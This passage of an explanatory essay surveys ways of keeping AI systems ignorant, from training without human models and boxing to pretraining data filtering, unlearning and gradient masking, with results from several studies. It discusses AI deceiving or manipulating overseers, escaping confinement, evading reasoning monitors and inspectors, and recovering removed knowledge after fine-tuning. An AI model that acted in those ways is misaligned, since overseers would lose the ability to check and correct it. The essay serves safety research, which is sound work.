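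But discovering the block should hardly increase the AI's suspicion. Suppose it starts with odds of one in a million that a distant superintelligence has tampered with it. If such a tamperer would certainly install a block, and honest makers would do so half the time, the odds rise only to two in a million. If the makers have told the AI about the block and the reasons for it, the odds barely change. An AI that weighs every small chance of an enormous catastrophe might investigate anyway, but a limited AI is meant to have narrow goals, and one that cares about little beyond a plate of strawberries has much less reason to. The AI in the story also has to think about distant superintelligences to suspect them of installing the block, so the block had already failed before the AI decided to remove it.

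The post gives no good reason to think exclusion is the harder of the two problems. Its author does not know how to make an AI robust against distant superintelligences, and concedes that the case rests on a single scenario open to many valid objections. Yudkowsky had no method for stable exclusion either.

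## Training an AI without knowledge of people

Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie would encounter plenty of evidence about people without modeling their minds, but nobody knew how to build it. A simpler way to keep an AI ignorant of people is to train it on data that contains little information about them. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argued for this in *Thoughts on Human Models*, a post on MIRI's blog. At the time, Ramana Kumar was a research scientist at DeepMind and a research associate at MIRI, and Scott Garrabrant was a research fellow at MIRI.

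Kumar and Garrabrant used the term "human model" for anything an AI has learned that predicts what people approve of, choose or do. Most plans for giving an AI good goals depend on such a model, because human values are hard to write down and the AI has to learn them from what people say and do. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted researchers to also work on safe systems without human models. They thought such practical research hardly existed, and they did not claim their arguments were decisive.

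### Why people would trust such an AI more

Suppose a city asks an AI to design its transport network. Engineers first run the AI on invented cities, and each time its plans look sensible and come with good arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant ask whether the engineers should now use its plan for the real city. They think this depends largely on whether the AI has a human model. An AI that knows only about transport has few ways to impress the engineers except by designing a good network. One that also understands the engineers could impress them with a bad plan that appeals to them.

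Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that 20 per cent of the AI's plans are good, and that the engineers approve 90 per cent of the good plans and 10 per cent of the bad ones. The chance that an approved plan is good is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

If the AI learns enough psychology to get 80 per cent of its bad plans approved, the chance becomes

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.22.

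The engineers' approval now means much less, even though they approve 82 per cent of the AI's plans instead of 26 per cent and it seems to have improved. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student practising on past exam papers instead of learning the subject.

Engineers can still misjudge an AI that has no human model. If they reject a plan, repair the AI and try again, they may eventually arrive at a version whose faults they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this effect to be weaker, because the engineers select only between versions, whereas an AI with a human model can look for persuasive plans every time it runs.

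Their second argument is about programming mistakes. If somebody accidentally reverses a sign in the goal of a puzzle-solving AI, it will try to fail at puzzles. The same mistake in an AI that tries to make people happy could lead it to make them miserable. If an AI accurately represents what people value, criminals who want to control it can also threaten those things. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a mistake could turn an AI that models people into one that manipulates them, because human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space".

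They give two more reasons to avoid human models, and both depend on how lifelike the models are. One is mindcrime, the suffering of a simulated person. For the other, they argue that a system that predicts beings with goals may develop parts with goals of their own, but they think human models make this only slightly more likely.

Garrabrant later preferred an argument about inspection. He thought that after twenty years of serious effort, researchers might be able to tell whether an AI was thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether an AI was modelling its overseers to help them or to deceive them, because the two kinds of thinking would look so similar. A ban on all human modelling would be easier to enforce, since inspectors could treat any sign of it as a warning. Inspectors would need to recognise a human model when they saw one, though the training data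 wouldn't need to be perfectly clean. TsviBT's conceptual Doppelgängers, substitute concepts that serve the same function as forbidden ones, could escape their notice.

### What developers would give up

An AI that doesn't understand people is harder to use. It might prove theorems or build objects atom by atom, but Kumar and Garrabrant point out that people would still have to use those abilities to make the future better. People would also have to specify every task exactly, and written goals usually leave out something that people care about. An AI that understood people could infer what was left out. For some tasks, imitating human thinking may also be the best method, and doing so would probably give the AI information about human preferences.

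It is also hard to know whether a system has a human model. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about the person who set it, and a transport network has to suit its passengers. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who debated the subject with Garrabrant in 2021, preferred to rate how much systems model people on a scale from 0 to 10. He thought a system's position depended mostly on its task, because marketing requires a lot of knowledge about people and physics requires little, however developers train the AI.

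During the debate Shah accepted that the training method matters too. A physics AI will learn much more about people if they judge its reasoning as well as its answers. Without such guidance, developers would have to let the AI discover how to reason through long trial and error, somewhat like evolution, and they might not understand the result. Garrabrant acknowledged this danger, but he was unsure which approach was riskier and wanted researchers to study both.

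Shah thought human oversight was far more likely to succeed. He agreed that an AI slightly more intelligent than people would have trouble betraying them if it had never learned how they think. But he worried more about a vastly more intelligent one. If it had goals, it would probably want more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world and the people in it. It might learn enough to deceive them before they noticed. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on this approach forever.

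Kumar and Garrabrant advised developers to decide early whether to include a human model, because it should be either very good or absent. The industry has since trained its main systems on human writing and refined them with human ratings. Shah thought developers would have turned to human feedback even if nobody had worried about safety, since asking people which answer they prefer is much easier than writing down a goal.

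### STEM AI

Hubinger (2020) made a more definite proposal in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Evan Hubinger was a research fellow at MIRI, which supported the work. His proposed system, STEM AI, learns only from abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers use transparency tools, which examine the inner workings of a neural network, to make sure it isn't thinking about anything else.

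Hubinger assesses every proposal by four criteria. One is outer alignment, which means that an AI would be safe if it became as good as possible at what its training rewards. He thinks STEM AI probably fails this test. A perfect solver of scientific problems would probably pursue things that help with almost any goal, such as resources, and this would bring it into conflict with people.

Inner alignment is about the goals and ways of thinking that a network actually acquires in training. Hubinger hopes that a real STEM AI would never become the dangerous perfect solver, but confining its reasoning to science would not guarantee this. If it were asked to design a better program for finding new molecules, that program might reason about the outside world even though the AI did not. Hubinger suggests either preventing the network from searching for ways to reach goals or limiting any such search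 to the immediate task. The second option resembles Cohen and colleagues' BoMAI, which optimizes only for reward in its current episode. Ignorance of people might make both options easier, because a network that models beings with goals is more likely to develop goals itself.

Training competitiveness means that developers could train the system as cheaply and easily as its rivals. Hubinger leaves open whether they could, because nobody knew how well machine learning would handle hard scientific problems compared with language or robotics. Researchers had already made progress on proving theorems and predicting the shapes of proteins.

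Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do what people want from advanced AI. Hubinger considers this one of the proposal's biggest weaknesses, because a STEM AI would be useless for many jobs. But if it cured major diseases or developed nanotechnology, the benefits could exceed those of any other kind of advanced AI.

Hubinger also worries that a STEM AI might speed up the development of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI, without making it any safer. Unlike the other ten proposals, a STEM AI couldn't help researchers make later AI systems safe, because making an AI safe for people requires thinking about people. He suggests having it work on uploading human minds to help with safety research, but he is unsure whether this is possible or would help.

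### An example: a battery designed without people

Suppose developers want a STEM AI to find a better solid electrolyte, the material in some batteries that lets charged atoms pass from one side to the other. They start with published papers, which contain names, universities, acknowledgements of funders and a lot of prose meant to persuade reviewers. The developers can delete all of that and keep the measurements. But scientists publish successes more often than failures, so even the measurements reveal something about what the scientists hoped to find.

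Units of measurement can also reveal facts about people and the Earth. The Celsius scale was originally based on the freezing and boiling points of water at Earth's atmospheric pressure. Reference tables often give a material's properties at 298.15 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room. The Earth's day has 86,400 seconds because ancient astronomers divided it into hours, minutes and seconds. The developers could remove these clues by converting all the figures to atomic units, which are based on the properties of the hydrogen atom.

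The software used to simulate materials is also full of English words, programmers' comments and dates. The developers could run the programs themselves and give the AI only the results. Simulations could also replace many of the published measurements, since the equations of quantum mechanics contain nothing about people. Somebody would still have to choose which materials to simulate, and would probably choose ones that people can make and afford.

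Finally, the developers have to describe the battery they want. It must work from −20 to 60 °C, be light enough to carry, cost little and not poison anyone. An AI with no concept of people wouldn't understand an instruction to avoid poisons, so the developers give it a list of permitted elements. A list that allows or forbids each of 90 elements contains up to 90 bits of information, some of it about which elements people mine and which harm them.

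The AI might infer from all this that somebody lives at roughly 300 kelvins, carries objects around and avoids cadmium. It would have very little evidence about which lies an engineer might believe. The separation is incomplete, but it might still prevent manipulation, much as Yudkowsky thought a partial exclusion might.

The drawback is that the developers discard the explanations in the papers, where chemists say why a material works and what to try next. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is evidence that an AI can solve a hard scientific problem without learning to reason from human prose. Shah cited it in his debate with Garrabrant, but he would have bet against this kind of training producing an AI that reasons well about science in general.

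### Whether it could find out the rest

Some people think that an AI with clean enough training data could never discover what its developers had left out. In 2022, a LessWrong contributor known as davidad proposed two conditions for this. The first is that the data would be just as likely in a very different universe, such as one where octopus-like minds made of silicon compounds had built the AI. Games of Go that a program plays against itself meet this condition. The second is that the computation is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same result. The AI therefore can't have access to a clock, a network or a source of random numbers.

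A theorem of information theory explains why this should work. Let X be a fact about people, D the training data, and f(D) everything the AI computes from the data. If nothing else about the world affects the computation, then

I(X; f(D)) ≤ I(X; D).

The AI's conclusions can't contain more information about X than its data does. If the data is independent of X, the conclusions contain no information about X, no matter how intelligent the AI is. A clock would be a second input, and tiny variations in its timing might carry information about the outside world.

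A reader objected that people also design the computer. For instance, if eight processors each add up part of a long list of numbers, the rounding errors in the total can reveal how the machine divided the work. The objection is correct, since the AI could then learn something about its makers from f itself. davidad replied that alien engineers would probably make many of the same choices. Even if they wouldn't, knowing the number of processors wouldn't teach an AI how to deceive an engineer, although it might help the AI break into the machine.

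Another reader brought up the errors that cosmic rays cause in computer memory. davidad cited rates of 0.2 to 20 errors per billion hours of use for each device, and estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took one to three million device-hours. That gives between

0.2 × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁶ = 0.0002 and 20 × 10⁻⁹ × 3 × 10⁶ = 0.06

errors in the whole training run. A run a hundred times as large would have at most about six, and because they are nearly random, they would tell the AI almost nothing.

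*I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, a LessWrong post from the same period, uses davidad's argument to conclude that an AI has no chance of learning virology if its data contains no virology. The post also claims that this containment does not reduce performance, so even selfish companies would use it. The first conclusion is too strong, because a probability of zero would require developers to be certain that the data was clean and the computer worked as intended.

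The claim about performance applies only to the sealed computer. Most of the drawbacks come from restricting the data. The battery AI couldn't meet davidad's first condition in full, because it has to know how atoms behave in our universe. Its developers could settle for data that would be equally likely whatever human psychology was like, but one reader pointed out that the choice and format of scientific problems reveal something about the people who set them. Another objection was that companies would want an AI that could improve medicine, which would need to know about the human body.

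Readers also asked how a STEM AI would prevent someone else from building an unrestricted AI a year later. Yudkowsky's main doubts about limited systems are about the same problem.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares said later

In March 2021, Yudkowsky commented on a draft by Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra about training AI systems that outperform people at particular tasks. He wrote that she probably wanted an AI that was "superhuman in engineering domains and infrahuman in human-modeling-and-manipulation", if that was possible at all. Cotra agreed that such an AI could be very valuable, because people might use it to reduce the danger from other AI projects.

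He also discussed an experiment in which researchers would train an AI not to mislead people who are easy to fool, then have people who are harder to fool check its answers. He added that the AI must not expect the second group to exist. In both comments he treated an AI's ignorance of people as useful but didn't say how to achieve it.

Late that year MIRI published a series of dialogues about whether people could make advanced AI safe. At the start of his dialogue with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said he was more optimistic partly because AI systems would at some point do most of the work. If Hubinger was right, a STEM AI could not do that work.

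MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In one item, he argues that an AI much more intelligent than people could probably manipulate its way out of confinement if people merely looked at its output. He adds that this is especially likely because developers train AI on terabytes of internet text instead of keeping it "ignorant of the latent causes of its source code and training environments". Those causes include the people who wrote the code and produced the data. The word "especially" suggests he thought ignorance would make escape harder without preventing it.

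In the same list, he explains why he doubts that a limited AI would be enough. He writes that a sponge is perfectly safe, but making one doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. He thinks the first people to build a powerful AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example is destroying all the world's graphics processors, which he offers only as a rough measure of the power required. In his view, no AI is both weak enough to be harmless and strong enough to carry out such an act.

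STEM AI is meant to avoid this dilemma by being powerful in science and weak in its understanding of people. Yudkowsky might reply with another item on the list, where he says that nobody can build an AI able to drive red cars but not blue ones. The comparison works for skills, because methods of reasoning that an AI learned from batteries would probably help it understand people too, once it had evidence about them. It works less well for contingent facts. A driver of red cars already knows everything needed to drive a blue one, but an AI trained only on batteries would not know what its operators fear. It would have to learn that from its conversations with them, and a pivotal act would probably give it many other opportunities to do so.

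In the central argument of their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI made with anything like current methods to acquire a mix of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards during training. This could happen to a STEM AI too, because its developers would still reward it for results without controlling which drives it acquired.

One critic of the argument pointed out that today's models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they at least have human-like concepts that their motives could form from. Kumar and Garrabrant don't mention the loss of these concepts as a drawback of avoiding human models, but it may be an important one. An AI that had never encountered kindness or honesty might be worse at deceiving people, but it would also be less likely to value either. How much this matters depends on whether models merely understand the values in their training data or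 come to share them.

### Whether developers would use it

The blog post *Boxing might work but we wont use it* (2023) is pessimistic for a different reason. It describes losing faith in containment after concluding that people would not use it well or even try, and it identifies no technical flaw in the method. The post says sensible developers would not rush to connect a powerful and poorly understood AI to the internet, and would keep machine learning papers and posts about AI safety out of its training data. But Microsoft had already given its Bing search engine a language model with internet access, apparently GPT-4, and free software made it easy for anyone to do something similar.

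The cheap sandbox in the LessWrong post doesn't solve this problem. A company might accept a sealed computer that cost almost nothing, but its customers want a system that can read their email and understand what they mean. Developers are more likely to accept a restriction that removes only knowledge almost no customer needs and leaves most of a model's knowledge of people intact.

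## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Leaving a few dangerous subjects out of a language model means giving up far less than raising an AI in a medieval valley or training it without any knowledge of people. Most researchers who filter training data also have a more modest aim. They want to stop people from misusing a model, while Yudkowsky, Cannell and Hubinger worried about what an AI might do by itself. But the filtering experiments also show how far developers can keep a system ignorant of one subject when it learns from much of the internet.

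### How developers filter training data

The training data for a large model can contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so developers sort them automatically, starting with the test that needs the least computing power. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe each stage in detail in *Deep Ignorance*. Their team came from Oxford University, the UK government's AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit group that publishes its models.

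The first stage is a keyword screen. O'Brien and colleagues gave a language model about 15,000 scientific papers related to biological threats and had it pick out terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing. A simple program then searched more than 400 million documents for these terms, which numbered about 6,000. About 92 per cent of the documents in the main training set contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks.

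A list of words can't distinguish a paper on altering viruses from a news report on a hospital outbreak that uses the same two terms. The second stage is therefore a classifier, a small neural network trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to estimate the probability that a document is dangerous. Developers choose a threshold and discard any document with a higher probability. When O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 50 per cent, the two stages together removed only 0.94 per cent of the main training set. They mostly used a threshold of about 1 per cent, so they also discarded documents that the classifier rated as probably harmless.

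Developers then have to replace the text they removed, because a model trained on less text might do worse for that reason alone. O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of the remaining text. In one version they also added scientific documents that the keyword screen had flagged but the classifier had cleared. They then trained models from scratch with identical settings, one on the original data and the others on the filtered data, and gave them all the same tests. Building and running the filter took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train a model.

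### What the filtered models knew

The models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 500 billion tokens in the main stage and 50 billion tokens of more specialised text in a final stage. O'Brien and colleagues concentrated on two filters. Both used only the keyword screen in the main stage, removing 8.42 per cent of documents. In the final stage, one filter again used only keywords and removed 9.36 per cent, while the other added the classifier and removed 4.96 per cent.

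The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice exam on facts that are harmless in themselves but related to making biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent on the full exam, so they dropped every question that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

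| Training data | Biological threats, multiple choice | Biological threats, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords alone in both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Classifier added in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the results, describes the best filtered scores as near random chance, which is 25 per cent. That is true of the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, the model in the bottom row still had half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing:

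(34.0 − 25) / (43.0 − 25) = 0.5.

Part of that may be skill at taking multiple-choice tests. The bottom row's higher average on general tests is not a broad improvement, since nearly all of the gain came from one test of guessing the last word of a passage. But neither filter did much damage to general knowledge, even though the keyword screen removed about one document in twelve.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of paper the filter had removed. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. The team does not consider this a large amount of text, because anyone who can run a short training session can run a longer one. It expects attackers to have more trouble finding good text. The WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to collect.

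The filter gave little protection once somebody supplied the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the right abstract was in the prompt. A model with a search engine could find such text for itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine without a model. Their reply covers only part of the danger, because a good model can also explain a paper to somebody who would not understand it alone.

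Circuit breaking, a 2024 method that scrambles a model's internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up, did better on this test. A model with this safeguard failed the questions even when given the abstract. But none of the defences tested withstood further training combined with supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the filtered models false biology, on the theory that a false belief would be harder to correct than a gap in knowledge. They had a language model rewrite the dangerous papers with errors in them, then mixed the results into the final stage of training. This often raised the models' scores on the exam. They suspect that even false papers taught the models enough vocabulary to guess better, and that the errors, invented separately for each paper, didn't form a coherent false belief.

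### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a similar experiment the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they asked a language model to write harmful and harmless ones and used these to compare several classifiers. They scored each classifier by combining the share of harmful documents it caught with the share of its warnings that were correct, with 1 as a perfect score.

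Chen and colleagues compared filters on artificial documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, scored 0.96 by following written instructions alone about what to flag, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. They used the small model because running the large one on the whole training set would have been too expensive. They also tried having the large model check the small one's decisions, but the resulting filtered model knew slightly more about weapons than a model trained without any filter. They suggest that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. If so, a high score on artificial documents is a poor guide to how well a filter will work.

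With the small classifier alone, accuracy on questions about weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33,

or a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores in general knowledge, computer code, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model was only 8.7 points better than chance to begin with, so the experiment reveals little about models that know a lot about weapons. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized. They left for later work the question of how much of the effect would survive further training or helpful text in the prompt.

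### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only one paragraph is dangerous. A model can also learn a surprising amount from small fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, trained on English documents but picked up some French from phrases quoted in them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore filters individual tokens. Its classifier looks at the text on both sides of each token, since "virus" can refer to an infection or to a computer program. In one version, the model reads the forbidden tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In the other, it sees a placeholder instead.

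The models Rathi and Radford trained had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, too few to show dangerous abilities. The researchers therefore tried to remove medicine, as a stand-in, while preserving biology. When placeholders replaced the filtered tokens, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the figure was about a 30th. The token-filtered model did about as well as guessing on two medical exams. It was slightly worse at biology and no worse at other subjects.

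Medicine and biology are very closely related, so the result counts against Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars, at least for facts in small models. The filtered models improved at medicine as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones, so the gap between them widened. A very large filtered model could still know more medicine than the ones tested.

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model needs some knowledge of a subject to recognise which questions to refuse. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained on data with whole documents filtered out refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think a token-filtered model easily distinguishes words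 it has learned from words it hasn't. But the token-filtered model was poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to make it refuse one and discuss the other.

### Why removal after training is weaker

Training a large model is expensive, so developers would rather remove knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning, than start again. The simplest form of unlearning reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. In 2024, "The WMDP Benchmark" introduced a more selective method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It pushes the model's internal activity in a random direction when the text concerns a forbidden subject, and is designed to leave that activity unchanged on other text.

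RMU lowered scores on dangerous questions, but the knowledge could return. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites several 2024 studies in which models recovered "unlearned" information after further training, sometimes on unrelated tasks, or revealed it when somebody rephrased a question.

The likely reason is that training changes a network only as much as necessary. Disrupting the path from stored facts to answers is enough to stop a model from answering questions about a virus, so the facts can stay in the weights. Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues support this explanation. They took a model that had already undergone circuit breaking and trained it further on ordinary Wikipedia text. Its score on biological threats quickly rose, while the filtered models' scores did not change after the same training. If the Wikipedia text had taught the first model the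 missing biology, it would have taught the filtered models too, so the first model must have kept that knowledge after circuit breaking.

In Rathi and Radford's tests with 1.8 billion weights, a model treated with RMU needed only a thirteenth as much further training to recover as a model with placeholders. But it needed two-thirds as much as a model trained on data filtered by whole documents, so filtering was not always much sturdier than unlearning. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives a more discouraging result for models that learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins. It reports that people could reverse the filtering at relatively low cost, and the researchers kept their models private for that reason. All the data came from public sources, so the scarcity of good text that O'Brien and colleagues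 rely on would not protect such a model. The paper recommends controlling who can get the models and the data.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combine filtering with unlearning during training. They remove the most medical fifth of the training text. After every fifty ordinary training steps, they take one reversed step on some of the removed documents, which keeps the model from learning much medicine. Their largest model, with about a billion weights, needed 2.09 million tokens of further training to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone and 0.15 million after filtering followed by RMU. The smallest model needed 3 times as many tokens as with filtering alone, and the largest needed 20 times as many, with only a small loss in general ability.

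Two million tokens is still only about a ten-thousandth of the original training data for a model of that size. When Glarou and Jaggi trained their two largest models for longer, the suppressed models were no worse at medical questions than token-filtered ones. O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood far more training, 300 million tokens, but the two studies measured different things. A model may learn to predict the usual phrasing of medical articles long before it can answer an exam question about them. Comparisons within one study are therefore more informative than comparisons between studies.

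### Confining knowledge to a part that can be removed

Shilov and colleagues tried to overcome the difficulty that a model's facts are spread across many weights. They set aside a small part of every layer of the network for the forbidden subject before training began. The method, Selective Gradient Masking, treats documents in three ways:

- When a document clearly belongs to the forbidden subject, the whole network reads it, but training changes only the reserved weights.
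- When a document clearly belongs elsewhere, the reserved part is off, and the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
- Any other document trains the whole network in the usual way.

After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero. The method improves on gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and others introduced in 2024.

Its main advantage is that it tolerates mistakes in the labels. Once the reserved part holds most of the knowledge about a subject, an unlabelled document on that subject mostly changes the reserved part, even though nobody told the computer to send it there. Shilov and colleagues showed this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the forbidden knowledge. In one run, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they removed the reserved part, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from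 965,000 tokens:

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7 per cent.

A filter that missed the same stories would have let all 144 million tokens through. The share that leaked also shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

In a more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and then removed its knowledge of biology, the subject of 3.7 per cent of the text. At the same level of general knowledge, the model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data, though the method required roughly 5 per cent more computation. Restoring the knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology, compared with 13 million after RMU and 85 to 92 million after filtering. Removing a reserved part of the model was therefore about as durable as filtering, and its advantage was that it coped better with mislabelled text. Shilov and colleagues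 expect that, as with filtering, the model could still use the missing facts if somebody put them in the prompt.

A developer who trains a model this way has two versions, one with the dangerous knowledge and one without. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to a network with a core that is always on and a separate module for each restricted subject. A hospital could use the virology module while the public got only the core. The developer would have to guard the complete model, because a thief who copied it would get every module.

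Nobody has yet shown that this works for the knowledge in a leading model. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that earlier experiments with gradient routing used models with at most 5 billion weights. Its own experiments use models with up to 32 billion, but they add removable parts to a model that has already finished its main training. These parts are meant to capture bad behaviour that the model learns later, and removing them leaves whatever the model already knew about biology in place.

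### Inferring a fact that nobody wrote down

A filter can remove every statement of a fact but leave evidence for it in other documents, as deliveries of clay revealed the kiln in Yudkowsky's basement example. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and co-authors tested whether language models can combine such evidence. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 extra training on the distances between familiar cities and a place known only as "City 50337". No document named the place, and all the familiar cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from it.

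The distances are enough to locate a hidden city. If it is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, it lies on a circle with a radius of about 3,100 kilometres around a point in the North Atlantic. A second distance narrows the location to two candidates, and a third shows which is correct. Training included about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities, with small errors added to the distances. Afterwards the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and give its country and local food.

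The model did this without writing down any reasoning, so people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning would have seen nothing. When Treutlein and co-authors put up to 200 of the examples into the prompt instead, the model did much worse, which suggests that it had worked out the answer during training. In other tasks, models estimated how biased a coin was from the results of single tosses, and wrote down a mathematical function after seeing only pairs of inputs and outputs. But the models were unreliable and never learned some of the functions.

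GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to connect the city with a new label. A model whose training data never described a dangerous technique would have to invent it, which is closer to what researchers ask of models trained only on historical text. The experiment is most worrying for filters that delete only a few key sentences about a field, because a filter that removes the whole field also removes most of the clues.

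Larger models probably do this better, though the evidence is still thin. In the clearest comparison, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, but the two differ in more than size. Later work has found other kinds of inference. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to draw conclusions about examples they see later, and cites a 2025 finding that models can infer what behaviour their training is teaching them.

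Rathi and Radford's results suggest the opposite. If larger models were filling the gaps by inference, filtering should have become less effective as the models grew, but it became more effective. However, their largest model was far smaller than today's leading systems and may have been too weak to make such inferences. A proper test would require training a leading model twice, once with material on a subject and once without it, which would be enormously expensive.

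### What the missing knowledge costs

Classifiers make two kinds of mistake, and reducing one usually increases the other. Shilov and colleagues report that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98 per cent of dangerous documents, but that only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are dangerous. For every 1,000 dangerous documents, it catches 980 and flags

980 / 0.44 ≈ 2,230

documents altogether, of which about 1,250 are harmless. It also misses 20. If one in a thousand of 400 million documents were dangerous, 8,000 dangerous ones would get through.

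Shilov and colleagues think such misses will matter more in larger models, which learn more from each example. They cite research on deliberately corrupted training data, in which the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. Rathi and Radford are less worried, because they found that even a poor classifier can make a good filter if developers set a strict threshold and train for long enough. A stricter threshold also discards more harmless text.

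The harmless text often comes from fields close to the dangerous one. Vaccine designers need to know how viruses infect cells and spread, and people who defend against biological attacks need to know what an attacker might do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that filtering seems to limit harmful abilities better when it covers a broad field than when it targets a narrow behaviour. If that is right, developers can't solve the problem just by removing less text, and doctors and defenders would lose the most.

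A filtered model may also try to answer questions it lacks the knowledge to answer well. When somebody asked one of Rathi and Radford's filtered models about dry lips, it replied fluently that they could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A developer might not mind giving nonsense to a would-be poisoner, but it could harm a patient. Filtered models would therefore also need training in when to refuse.

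Developers might avoid some of the drawbacks of filtering by giving people they trust access to the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping dangerous material in a database that the model can consult only for approved users. Their open-book test showed that a filtered model can use a paper it has never seen before, which is a weakness of filtering but would help approved users here. This works only while the company runs the model on its own computers, because anyone who downloads the weights can supply whatever text they have.

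The method also works better for some kinds of content than others. Earlier researchers filtered out insults and other toxic text, and their models sometimes became easier to prompt into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that being rude takes no special information, while culturing a particular virus depends on precise facts from a few documents, the kind of facts Drexler calls contingent.

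Governments could use the same tools to hide facts from the public. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that keyword filters can remove a historical event and that classifiers can remove a point of view. Somebody who filtered a public dataset could affect other companies' models without the companies' knowledge. Publishing what a filter removes would make such abuse easier to detect, but it would also show people where to look for dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and kept the removed documents private.

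### What developers say they do

Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories use basic data filtering as a safety measure. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the training data of a model whose weights it released, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). EleutherAI complained that none of the companies that report filtering had described their methods, how much data they removed or what difference it made. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that the companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". She thought they kept quiet because of competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits.

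The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed duplicates, sexually explicit material and sensitive personal information from the training data. For now, they rely on training the finished model to follow safety principles, and they plan to add filters for specific harms later.

Companies have reason to hesitate over filtering, because a mistake in a filter can spoil an expensive training run, while developers can adjust a refusal in an afternoon. A company that keeps its weights private and monitors its users has several other safeguards, but if it publishes the weights, filtering is among the few that a user can't easily switch off. Chen and colleagues would also like developers to filter out papers on how AI systems could deceive people, which would target risks closer to the ones that worried MIRI.

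## Keeping a model unaware that it is being tested

A model that has not learned about AI, for example from papers on how AI systems could deceive people, might not realise that it is being tested, or might not know what its testers are looking for. The simulated-world proposals depended on this ignorance, because the inhabitants of those worlds must never learn that anybody is watching. Present language models, however, already know a lot about AI.

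### What a language model knows about itself

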